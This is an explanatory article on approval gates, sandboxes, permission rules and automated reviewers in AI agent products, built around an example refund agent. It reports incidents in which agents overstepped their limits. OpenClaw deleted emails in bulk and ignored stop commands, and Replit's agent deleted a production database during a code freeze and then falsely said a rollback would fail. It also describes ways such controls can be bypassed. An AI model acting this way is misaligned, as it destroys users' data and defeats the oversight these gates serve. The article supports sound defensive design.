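# Human approval gates and automatic-action switches in AI agents

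## What an approval gate and an action switch are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which acts in steps towards a goal that a user gives it. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to do one thing through software, such as sending an email, running a command or refunding an order. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, carries it out and passes the result back, and the model then chooses its next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that gives an agent its constraints, monitoring and control points.

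An approval gate is one such control point, where the harness holds a proposed action until somebody approves it. The gate sits outside the model, so the action cannot run without approval even if the model misunderstands its instructions. An instruction such as "check with me before spending money" depends on the model, which may misread it or lose track of it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) objects that the plain-language rule files some coding agents read are enforced only by the model that is supposed to obey them.

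Turning on an action switch, or action flag, puts an agent in automatic-action mode, where some or all of its actions run without a person approving each one. A switch can cover a whole agent, one class of action or one group of users.

Gates are common in commercial products. Of the 21 production agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 16 let users limit in advance which folders, services or networks the agent could reach.

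### One refund, from proposal to payment

An imaginary online shop has an agent that handles complaints. A customer writes that a $32 lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and concludes that the shop owes the customer a refund. It produces a tool call whose arguments are the order number, the refund amount and the card the customer paid with.

The harness checks the call against its rules, which require review for refunds. It records the proposal as needing review and sends nothing to the payment provider. A staff member then sees the proposal on a screen. DevRev's *Safety*, the documentation for a workplace assistant, describes a typical layout: the proposed call with its arguments and a short description, buttons to approve or reject, and a choice between approving only this call and approving for the rest of the chat. The same prompt offers an allow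 rule, a standing instruction that lets a class of actions run without asking. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows a similar card when it proposes an action in a connected app, with choices that can include "Deny", "Allow once" and "Always allow". One click on such a card can therefore also approve later actions.

If the staff member approves the call, the harness sends it to the payment provider and returns the confirmation to the agent, which writes to the customer. If the staff member rejects it, no money moves, and the agent receives the refusal as the result of the call and has to find another way to deal with the complaint.

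The shop's agent proposes 2,000 refunds a week. At one minute each, a person needs about 33 hours to review them, most of a full-time job. So the owner asks whether refunds of up to $50, paid back to the original card, could run automatically while the rest still wait for approval.

### What the agent can do, when it must ask, who answers

According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing*, every permission system has to define what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Since 2026, it has also become practical to choose who answers those requests, because the reviewer need not be a person. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each of these, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the common values.

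| Setting | What it controls | Common values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sandbox_mode` | What the agent is able to do | `read-only`: inspect files only. `workspace-write`: edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder. `danger-full-access`: no boundary |
| `approval_policy` | When it must ask | `untrusted`: before any command outside a trusted set. `on-request`: when it needs to cross the boundary. `never`: no prompts |
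| `approvals_reviewer` | Who answers | `user`: the person. `auto_review`: a second model, for eligible requests |

A sandbox is a technical boundary on what the agent can read, write or reach, whatever it decides to do. In Codex, the operating system enforces this boundary on the agent and any program it starts. Under the default `workspace-write` mode, the agent has no network access, and even inside the project folder it cannot write to the subfolder that holds the project's version history.

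The value `never` shows why it is useful to keep the settings apart, because someone who knows only that approvals are off knows very little about the risk. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `never` with `read-only` as a common combination for non-interactive runs. Although `never` sounds like the most permissive choice, this pairing is about as restrictive as Codex gets, since the agent can only read files and never asks for approval to do more. If `never` is paired with `danger-full-access` instead, the agent can alter any file on the machine and use the network without prompting.

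Changing the reviewer leaves the other two settings unchanged. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent gains no access to new folders or the network, and a separate model answers requests that would otherwise have stopped for a person. This model reviews nothing under `never`, since no requests arise, and it does not review actions inside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use that OpenAI published on its alignment blog, 9,280 of 10,000 actions (roughly 93%) stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The sandbox limited these actions, and the choice of reviewer made no difference to them. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, and each would have interrupted someone in manual mode.

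Other products make the same distinction less clearly. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands after the user has chosen to allow everything, but the editor's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the sandbox does not cover every tool. OpenAI explains that a stricter permission for an app in ChatGPT changes when ChatGPT asks for approval but does not end the app's access, so a user who wants that must disconnect the app separately.

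The shop's payment tool could limit what the agent can do by refusing any amount above $50 and any destination other than the original card. Which refunds wait for approval is a separate choice, and so is whether a clerk or a model handles those that wait. If the owner lets small refunds run automatically but leaves the tool able to pay any sum to any account, the $50 limit depends entirely on the software that sorts the refunds.

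### The range from forbidden to unchecked

A designer can treat each class of action differently, and current products offer examples all the way along the range.

The strictest setting forbids the action without showing an approval prompt. Codex, for example, has rules that match the beginning of a command and either allow it outside the sandbox, prompt for approval or forbid it. In the shop, changing the bank account that receives customers' payments might be forbidden. A draft-only setting is a little looser. The agent can prepare work but has no means of carrying it out. Open WebUI, an interface for running AI models, has a plan mode of this kind. *Approvals and plan mode* explains that the mode removes the tools that write, so the agent can research and produce a plan, but implementation starts only after the user approves it.

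The next option is to ask for approval every time. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting for connected apps requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything from the app or changes anything in it. This mode has become less common among coding agents. Claude Code still asked before every file write and shell command by default in March 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative. Anthropic called that default safe but conceded that users could not start a large task and leave it unattended.

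Codex asks at a boundary when `workspace-write` and `on-request` are used together. It recommends this pairing when the project folder is under version control, which makes edits easy to reverse, and `read-only` when it is not. The boundary can also be a level of risk. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the company's principle that everyday low-risk actions should proceed without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting applies much the same idea to apps. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need the extra review include purchases and other financial transactions, so a refund might need it too.

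An automated reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. The most prominent example, Claude Code's auto mode, passes every tool call through a classifier, while the Codex reviewer receives only boundary requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) gave August 14 as the start date for new sessions. Visual Studio Code's "Assisted permissions" also uses a model to assess each call, and sends the calls that the model does not approve to the user.

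These products are hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe. An action that the classifier passes runs without any person having seen it, and most people would describe that as trusting the model. The claim has some support, since auto mode hands control back to the person after repeated blocks.

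The most permissive settings let an agent act without any check. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has one named "Skip all approvals". According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the agent does not pause under this setting, and no automatic check replaces the person. Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts every action, file and connected service involved in the task.

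Several products have a separate switch that makes the looser modes available. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, a user of the ChatGPT desktop app has to enable automatic review or full access in the settings before either appears in the permissions menu, and enabling a mode does not select it or change existing chats. An organisation's administrator may also control the switch through a managed setting that users cannot override. Visual Studio Code shows a blocked permission level greyed out in the menu. The default matters as much as these controls because it applies to everyone who never opens the menu.

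### Acting after consent and acting unless vetoed

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 paper on the remote control of undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels between full human control and full computer autonomy. They wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, according to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. The book also mentions a complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them, and says the original paper was never meant to give any.

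Two neighbouring levels on that scale matter a great deal for agents. At one, which follows a consent rule, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At the next, which follows a veto rule, it tells the human what it has chosen and goes ahead unless the human stops it. The two rules lead to different results when the human does nothing. If the shop's only reviewer is ill for a week, the consent rule leaves 2,000 refunds waiting and customers complain. Under a veto rule that sends refunds at five o'clock unless someone objects, all 2,000 go out unread. An approval gate follows the consent rule. Codex applies that rule even when the reviewer is a model, so an action does not run if its review times out.

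The drawback of a single ladder is that it makes every step towards automation look like a step away from human control. Shneiderman (2020) argued for treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both. The Codex settings fit this two-dimensional view better than they fit the ladder. An agent in `workspace-write` may take thousands of steps with nobody watching, while a person still sets the boundary and decides what crosses it.

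### How a gate and a switch can each fail

When a gate asks for approval too often, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users were accepting 93% of prompts at the time, though the rate would also be high if most proposals were harmless. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. Some users respond by removing the gate. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic found many users had already weakened or bypassed the permission checks through their own settings. The UT Austin slides list "the more often the agent asks, the safer I am" as a common misunderstanding.

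The shop's clerk can easily cut the week's 33-hour queue to about five and a half hours by spending ten seconds on each refund instead of sixty. The records will show a person's approval beside every payment either way, and will differ only if the system also logs the time spent.

Turning on an automatic-action switch too early lets an agent's errors take effect unchecked. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to a sandbox configuration so broad that the agent could write to live systems during a development task. A narrower sandbox would have contained the error. When no one has to approve an action, the sandbox is often the last safeguard against a mistake.

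For refunds, the $50 limit caps the loss on each payment but not the number of payments. If the agent gets one refund in a hundred wrong, and every refund qualifies for automatic payment, it will pay 20 wrong refunds a week, losing up to $1,000. Scattered mistakes like these may cost less than 33 hours of a clerk's time. A repeated mistake is worse. If the agent misreads a change in the returns policy, it will pay every claim that fits the misreading until someone checks the payments.

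## Deciding which actions must wait for approval

The shop owner's plan sorts refunds by amount and adds one condition, that the money goes back to the original card. The condition matters more than the amount, because a $30 refund to a stranger's card is a loss, while a $60 refund for a lamp that arrived broken is money the shop already owed. Designers of agent products weigh several such properties together, and most of their published criteria can be grouped into five tests.

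### Five tests for an action

One test is whether anyone can undo the action, because staff can check a reversible action afterwards and correct any mistake. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files, sorts actions mainly this way. It treats scrolling a page as always reversible and uploading a file as always irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). A payment falls in between. For example, a shop that issues a refund by mistake can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse.

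The harm an action can do depends on what it affects. The same delete command can clear a scratch folder or wipe storage that a whole company uses. Anthropic counts it as an honest mistake when an agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an attempt to run migrations, which restructure stored data, on a production database.

Actions that reach other people or outside systems need more care than those that don't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the term externality for whether an action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that tried to share a debugging script by posting it to a public snippet service. The user might have considered the script confidential, and any copies strangers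 made could not be recalled.

Data sensitivity needs its own test because an agent can do harm by reading data, even if it changes nothing. Yan's scheme gives a tool that fetches bank records two separate labels, one for reading and one for handling financial data. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. It had changed nothing, but the tokens might have belonged to a different task.

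The last test, whether the user asked for the action or the agent inferred it, is the hardest to apply. One user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Both actions were related to what the user wanted, but Anthropic treats anything the agent chooses for itself, beyond what the user's message establishes, as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

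Anthropic's current rules for Claude Code require users to be specific about what they authorise. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but Anthropic accepts "force-push this branch" as explicit intent. The user also has to name whatever makes the action dangerous. If the user tells the agent it can force-push but doesn't name the branch, the action stays blocked.

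An action can pass this last test and still deserve an approval prompt. Yan gives the example of booking an airport ride that the user's task requires. The booking doesn't go beyond what the user asked for, but many people would like the agent to check before it spends their money.

### Claude Code's three tiers

In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Code's auto mode applies tests like these. Most actions never reach the classifier, because two tiers that use less compute handle them first.

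The tier that takes the least computation holds a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, together with the user's own allow rules. When auto mode starts, Claude Code drops very broad allow rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. A user who is tired of prompts may have allowed every shell command, and if that rule stayed active, the commands most capable of damage would bypass the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to drop will always be incomplete.

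The next tier covers file edits inside the project folder. These run without a classifier call because the user can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and file operations outside the project folder.

The classifier starts from more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups.

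| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Force-pushing over history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Degrade security posture | Disabling logging, installing keys that give lasting access, changing the agent's own permission settings |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code copied from outside projects, searching credential stores for usable tokens, sending data to a service the user never named |
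| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, changing shared resources or jobs the agent did not create |

Three of these groups follow fairly directly from the five tests, but the rules against degrading security fit the tests less well. Switching off a log, for example, destroys no data, reaches nobody outside and is quick to undo, so it would score as mild on most of the tests. It belongs on the list because it makes later mistakes harder to notice.

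Anthropic also lists exceptions for harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing a software package that the project already declares or pushing to the session's own working branch. By default, the classifier treats everything except the project the user is working in as "outside", but an organisation can mark its own servers, storage and code hosts as trusted.

The set of blocked actions changes as a product develops. In March, the block list included pushing straight to the main branch. Anthropic now allows pushes to any branch of the current project by default, except branches whose names mark them as deployment targets, though the classifier still checks what each push contains. The block list has also grown much longer, and now covers changing a production feature flag and merging a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that no person has approved.

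The tiers with fewer checks have also become stricter. An edit inside the project folder no longer passes automatically if it touches a protected path, such as the folder that holds Claude Code's own settings. Reads were the weakest point of the original scheme because a read-only tool can still open a private file. Claude Code now asks the user the first time the agent tries to read something outside its working folders.

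### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI also uses a model, but only for actions that developers' rules leave undecided. Developers mark each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an "always" action and runs a "never" action without asking. For a "maybe", a model judges whether the particular action needs a person's approval. Mozannar and colleagues give clicking a button as an example of a "maybe". One click may open a menu, while another may submit an order.

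In Magentic-UI, the model decides whether an action needs the user's approval, while Claude Code's classifier decides whether the action may run. An overcautious decision gives the Magentic-UI user an unnecessary prompt, whereas in Claude Code it blocks the action and the agent has to look for another way. If either system misses a risky action, the action runs without anyone reviewing it. Magentic-UI has the advantage that uploads and other "always" actions go to a person regardless of the model's decision. But if a developer wrongly marks an action as never irreversible, neither the model nor the user gets a chance to catch the mistake.

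Docker's software for running agents makes a similar three-way split without using a model. According to Docker's *Permissions*, each call has a label of safe, destructive or unknown, and the session's mode determines how calls with each label are handled. In "balanced" mode, safe calls run and all others prompt the user. "Restricted" mode, meant for unattended runs, denies every call not labeled safe, since nobody is there to answer a prompt.

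### Why a tool's description is not enough

All three systems depend on a person or a program classifying actions correctly. Doing this by hand is practical for a shop with six tools but much harder for an assistant that connects to dozens of outside services and may discover new tools while it works. Yan therefore tested whether a model could do the classifying from the tools' descriptions.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Three people independently labelled 120 of them by action type (read, delete, send, spend and so on), data sensitivity and externality, and they agreed closely. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and lists of inputs. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100.

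On those 100 unseen tools, the model matched the full set of action labels in 69.0% of cases and the main action in 90.0%. The difference comes from secondary effects that the model missed or added. For example, a booking tool might charge a card and email the hotel. If the model labels the tool only as spending, it has the main action right, but a user's rule about sending messages will not apply to the tool. Agreement was 77.8% on data sensitivity and 86.9% on externality.

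Yan then simulated a user who sets "never" for a category of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the category and stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The action labels also changed between repeated runs for five of ten difficult tools, but for none of ten clear ones.

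Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates would probably be lower on an ordinary collection. Simpler methods did worse than the model, which got every action label right for 72.5% of the 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching. Yan still concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

Even a correct label can't show whether a particular call needs approval, because it describes everything the tool might do. The shop's refund tool gets the same "spends money" label whether the refund is $3 or $3,000. Yan's model does not use the arguments of a call. The people who supplied the reference labels worked from the developer's description, which no central authority checks, without running the tools or reading their code.

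A call's effect can also depend on facts outside its text. In an example from Wang and colleagues, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user has organised the project. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the classifier. If a command would delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier cannot find the variable's value, it blocks the command until the agent or the user supplies the exact path.

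Rules can match a call's arguments, within limits. Docker lets users write a rule for one tool with a particular argument, such as edits to files in one folder. Anthropic lets deny and ask rules match a single input, but not allow rules, reasoning that one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe. It also warns that patterns meant to restrict a shell command's arguments are fragile, since the same request can be written in many ways, and directs users who need a firm limit to the sandbox. These patterns compare text, so a numeric limit such as "up to $50" needs a hook, a small program that the harness runs before the call and that can do arithmetic.

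### Which rule wins

Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 14 let users write rules or policies. With several rules, two will eventually match the same call, so the harness needs a fixed way to choose between them.

Claude Code and Docker's software both check deny rules first, so if an administrator forbids a class of action, nobody can permit part of it with a narrower allow rule. Docker then checks allow rules before ask rules, while Claude Code does the reverse. Neither product gives a more specific rule priority over a general one within that order.

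For example, suppose the shop's owner writes two rules, and the agent proposes a refund that matches at least one of them.

| Owner's rules | Deny, ask, allow (Claude Code) | Deny, allow, ask (Docker) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow all refunds; ask about refunds to a new card | Refunds to a new card wait | Refunds to a new card run |
| Ask about all refunds; allow refunds to the original card | Every refund waits | Refunds to the original card run, the rest wait |

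Under Claude Code's order, the most restrictive matching rule wins, as it does in Yan's prototype. Mistakes in the rules usually cause needless prompts, which the clerk will complain about within a day. Under Docker's order, a broad allow rule silently cancels the ask rule, and the owner may not find out until money has gone to the wrong card. Docker tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule wherever they need confirmation. However, Docker's order makes it easy to ask by default and exempt a few safe cases. Under Claude Code's order, an allow rule cannot override an ask rule, so the owner has to write the ask rule to exclude the safe cases.

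The order of checks also matters beyond the three lists. Anthropic documents six steps for checking a tool call in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The call passes through hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode and allow rules, and if it is still undecided, it goes to a function that the developer writes. If a developer puts a spending limit in that function but also places the payment tool on the allow list, the allow rule approves every payment before the function runs, so the limit is never applied. The kit prints a warning for some configurations of this kind. A check that must apply to every call belongs in a hook, because hooks run first. A hook's approval does not cancel the deny and ask rules that follow.

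### How much one approval covers

A designer also has to choose what the person is approving. The smallest unit is a single call, but even that needs defining, because one line of shell text can chain several commands. When Claude Code matches such a line against allow rules, every command must qualify by itself, while the classifier treats the whole chain as one action because the commands take effect together.

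When users approve a plan, they make the decision before the agent starts. Magentic-UI lists the planned steps in plain language, and the user can edit them before accepting. Mozannar and colleagues describe a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. Correcting the plan takes a few seconds, whereas someone approving each call separately might not notice the problem until checkout. However, a plan leaves out details the agent has yet to discover, such as the final price. Magentic-UI therefore keeps its action guard running after the user accepts the plan, and asks for approval again if the agent needs a new plan.

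When users approve a finished plan in Claude Code, they also choose how its steps will be reviewed. If auto mode is available, one option approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode, which changes who reviews the steps. Another approves the plan but keeps a prompt for each edit.

An agent can also be required to get approval before crossing a set boundary, as in Codex. Magentic-UI lets the user list the websites that the agent may visit and asks about any other. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval opens those hosts for that command only. If a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval for all future sessions in that project if it was for a shell command, but only until the session ends if it was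 for a file edit.

The largest unit that people commonly approve is a finished piece of work. A coding agent can edit files for an hour before a person reads the complete change and decides whether to merge it. By default, Claude Code may open a pull request that matches the user's request but may not approve its own. A finished change is easier to judge than forty separate edits, some of which the agent later reversed. The method works only if nothing important happens before the review. Code on a side branch usually affects nobody, but an automated build can run it, so Anthropic blocks commits that would leak secrets that way.

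Refunds have no natural equivalent, because every payment takes effect when the agent makes it. The shop could create one by having the agent add refunds to a list, which a clerk must approve before the payment provider processes it at five o'clock. The clerk would then make one decision a day about several hundred payments.

### Sorting five refund actions

The owner can now sort what the complaints agent does.

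| Action | What decides it | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the order and the returns policy | Changes nothing, and the customer's details stay inside the shop | Run |
| Add a proposed refund to the order's notes | Staff can delete the note, and no customer sees it | Run |
| Pay a refund | The amount and the destination | Up to $50 to the original card: candidate for automatic action. Anything else: wait |
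| Refund everyone who bought the same lamp | The agent inferred it, and it makes many payments at once | Wait |
| Raise the agent's own refund limit | Weakens the check on every later payment | Forbid |

A label on the refund tool cannot determine which refunds need approval. A payment of $32 to the original card, one of $320 to the same card and one of $32 to a card number from the customer's email all use the same tool with the same description. To tell them apart, the harness has to read the arguments and compare them with the order record. It should look up the original card itself, because an agent that is mistaken about the card will repeat the mistake when it describes the payment.

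It is also easy to misjudge who asked for a refund. The agent works for the owner, whose instructions authorise refunds that follow the returns policy. The customer's email is a claim that the agent must assess. If the email includes a request to send the money to a different card, that request carries no authority and may be a prompt injection, which is an attempt to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it reads.

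The $50 limit does not cap the number of payments, so the mass refund could still go through without approval. Suppose three customers report broken lamps and the agent concludes, perhaps correctly, that the whole batch was faulty. It then refunds all 400 buyers. Each refund is $32 and goes to the original card, so it meets the rule for automatic action. The total is $12,800, and 397 of those customers never complained. To prevent this, the harness has to check more than the details of each payment, such as whether the order has an open complaint or how many refunds the agent has already made that day.

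## Building the state in which an action waits for review

A refund that needs approval may wait overnight or over a weekend. Meanwhile, the server may restart, a colleague may change the order, and the agent may lose part of its conversation with the customer. The harness therefore stores the proposed refund in a database, with a status that determines what can happen to it next. Telling the agent to wait instead takes much less work, but two incidents show how that can fail.

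### Why a written instruction is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026). The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

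The agent then began deleting mail in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and had told it to stop three times by 6:03, while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

An approval gate would have held every deletion until Yue approved it, so she would not have needed to reach the computer in time. Yan similarly concludes from the incident that a person who steps in after an agent has started may be too late. Compaction changes only the text that the model reads, so it could not have removed a gate in the harness. However, the gate would have had to inspect terminal commands, because the agent was using them to delete the mail. A login that let the agent read mail but not delete it would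 have protected the inbox without that inspection.

Replit's agent also acted against written instructions in July 2025, when it deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an app. SaaStr later wrote that it had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters during a code freeze, when nobody may change the code. The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles anyway. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

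According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze. Under an enforced freeze, the harness would have rejected every command that changed code or data until a person lifted the freeze. An approval prompt would have been weaker protection, because a person might have approved the delete command in the belief that it would clear test data. Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr admits it had not expected.

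Replit responded by removing the agent's access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones automatically. Replit says the agent's sessions now hold only the connection to the development database, and that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags any change that could remove data and asks the user to approve it.

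The shop can protect its money in the same way by keeping the payment provider's key in the harness, where the agent cannot read it. An agent that held the key and could run code might bypass the gate by paying a refund without calling the refund tool. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of agents in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The first is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

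Software can also verify that a gate is in place, though it has no comparable way to check an instruction in a prompt. LatticeFlow's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions (Claude Managed Agent)* describes an automatic check that retrieves every tool available to a Claude agent. The agent passes only if each enabled tool either requires approval or is on a list of exceptions.

### Nine states and the moves between them

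Nine states are enough to describe an action from the agent's proposal to its outcome. The harness adds information to the record at each state.

| State | What the harness stores | Permitted next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | The tool, the exact arguments, a unique call ID and the task the call belongs to | Waiting; rejected, if a rule forbids the action; approved, if a rule allows it without review |
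| Waiting (review required) | The deadline and who may decide | Approved, edited, rejected, expired |
| Edited | The new arguments beside the original ones, and who changed them | Approved; waiting, if a second person must agree; rejected |
| Approved | Who approved, when, and which arguments | Running; rejected, if a later check fails; expired |
| Running | The start time and the key that identifies this payment to the provider | Done, failed |
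| Done | The result, including the provider's confirmation number | None |
| Rejected | Who or what refused the action, and why | None |
| Expired | When the deadline passed | None |
| Failed | The error, and whether any part of the action took effect | None |

An action can start running only after approval, so a restart, a missed deadline or another message from the agent cannot trigger a waiting refund. The last four states are final. To try again after a refusal, the agent must make a new proposal, which gets a new ID and needs its own approval.

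"Approved" and "done" should be separate states because an approved action does not always run. For example, some agents tested with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) toolkit for testing AI models, run their own tools, so Inspect reviews the tool calls in each model response before passing it on. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains that Inspect checks these calls in order and stops at the first rejection. It then discards all the calls in that response, including any it has just approved. Its log can therefore contain an approval for a call that never ran, and counting approvals as completed actions would give the wrong total.

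A designer also has to choose what happens when the gate itself malfunctions. Inspect rejects a tool call that matches no policy. It also rejects a call if the code that formats it for the reviewer crashes, so that nobody has to approve something they cannot see properly. Yan's prototype sends the call to the user if a rule is missing or the classifier fails. Both designs prevent a fault in the gate from letting an action through.

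A gate also has to cover every way the agent can act. The model provider calls some outside tools itself while the model is still writing its response, so Inspect cannot approve those calls. If an approval policy is active, Inspect stops with an error when a developer tries to use such a tool, even if the policy names only other tools.

### A $180 refund

A customer buys two lamps for $90 each and writes on Sunday evening that they arrived broken. The agent proposes a refund of $180 to the original card. The amount is above $50, so the harness moves the refund to "waiting" and sets a three-day deadline. If the server restarts that night, the refund will still be waiting on Monday, because the harness has already saved it to the database.

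On Monday morning a clerk opens the customer's photos, sees one broken lamp and one intact, and changes the amount to $90. The record now contains both figures, so the owner can later see how often staff correct the agent and by how much.

The harness must check the edited amount as if it were new, because any earlier check applied to a different number. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates this with an agent that books time off. An employee with five days of leave asks for three, and the agent confirms that the balance is enough. The employee then changes the form to 100 days. The agent does not check the edited form, so the software that books the leave must catch the error. The shop's harness checks that $90 is no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refunds.

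The clerk also needs the authority to make the refund. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, the software developer Holloran (2026) describes a support worker who approves a $5,000 refund that they were not allowed to issue by hand. The approval button would give the worker a power that the company had withheld. Holloran recommends checking the reviewer's permission both when the reviewer clicks and when the action runs, since the reviewer's role can change while the action sits in a queue.

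When the clerk approves the $90 refund, the approval covers one tool, one order, one card and one amount. The safest way to enforce this is to run the stored copy of the call. If the harness instead asked the agent to produce the call again, the model might return to its original figure of $180, and the clerk's approval would then apply to the amount the clerk had corrected.

Inspect follows this approach for the tools it runs itself, rebuilding the call from the approved arguments. Custom approval code can change a call only by returning a "modify" decision with the new version. If the code alters the call directly and then approves it, the call does not run. A "modify" decision may change only the arguments, because using a different tool would make it a different action.

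When a separate system handles approvals, LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, advises developers to submit a changed request as a new job instead of rewriting the original. In the shop, the clerk would reject the $180 refund and the agent would propose one for $90, which the clerk would have to approve. This stricter rule keeps each record simple because its arguments never change, but it also makes the clerk decide twice about one lamp, so most shops would probably prefer to allow edits.

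A payment can become wrong after approval even if its arguments stay the same. Suppose another clerk refunds the broken lamp by phone before the harness runs the payment. LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before making any change. The shop's harness looks up the order again and rejects the payment if it finds a refund for the same lamp. An approval also needs a time limit. Without one, a refund that a clerk approved in June could run in September when someone clears a backlog.

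In this case the order has not changed, so the harness marks the refund as running and sends the $90 request to the payment provider. The provider pays, but the server restarts before the harness can save the confirmation.

When the server comes back, the record shows a refund that started and has no result. The harness cannot determine whether the customer has the money. If the first payment went through and the harness sends it again, the customer receives $180 in total. That matches the agent's original proposal, so someone checking the accounts might not notice the mistake.

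The solution is to make the payment idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Holloran recommends tying each such action to the ID of the tool call and refusing to run the same ID twice. This also covers a clerk who double-clicks "Approve". After a restart, though, checking the shop's own database is not enough, because the payment is what the database failed to record. The harness therefore sends the ID with the payment. A provider that supports such IDs recognises the repeat and returns the original confirmation without paying again. If the provider does not support them, the harness should search for an existing payment before it retries, and leave the decision to a person if it cannot tell whether one was made.

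Some frameworks repeat work even when nothing has crashed. A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes, and a developer pauses one by calling `interrupt()`. When the program resumes, it starts that node again from the beginning. If the shop's developer had put the code that emails the customer before the `interrupt()` call, the customer would get the email twice. LangChain therefore tells developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node.

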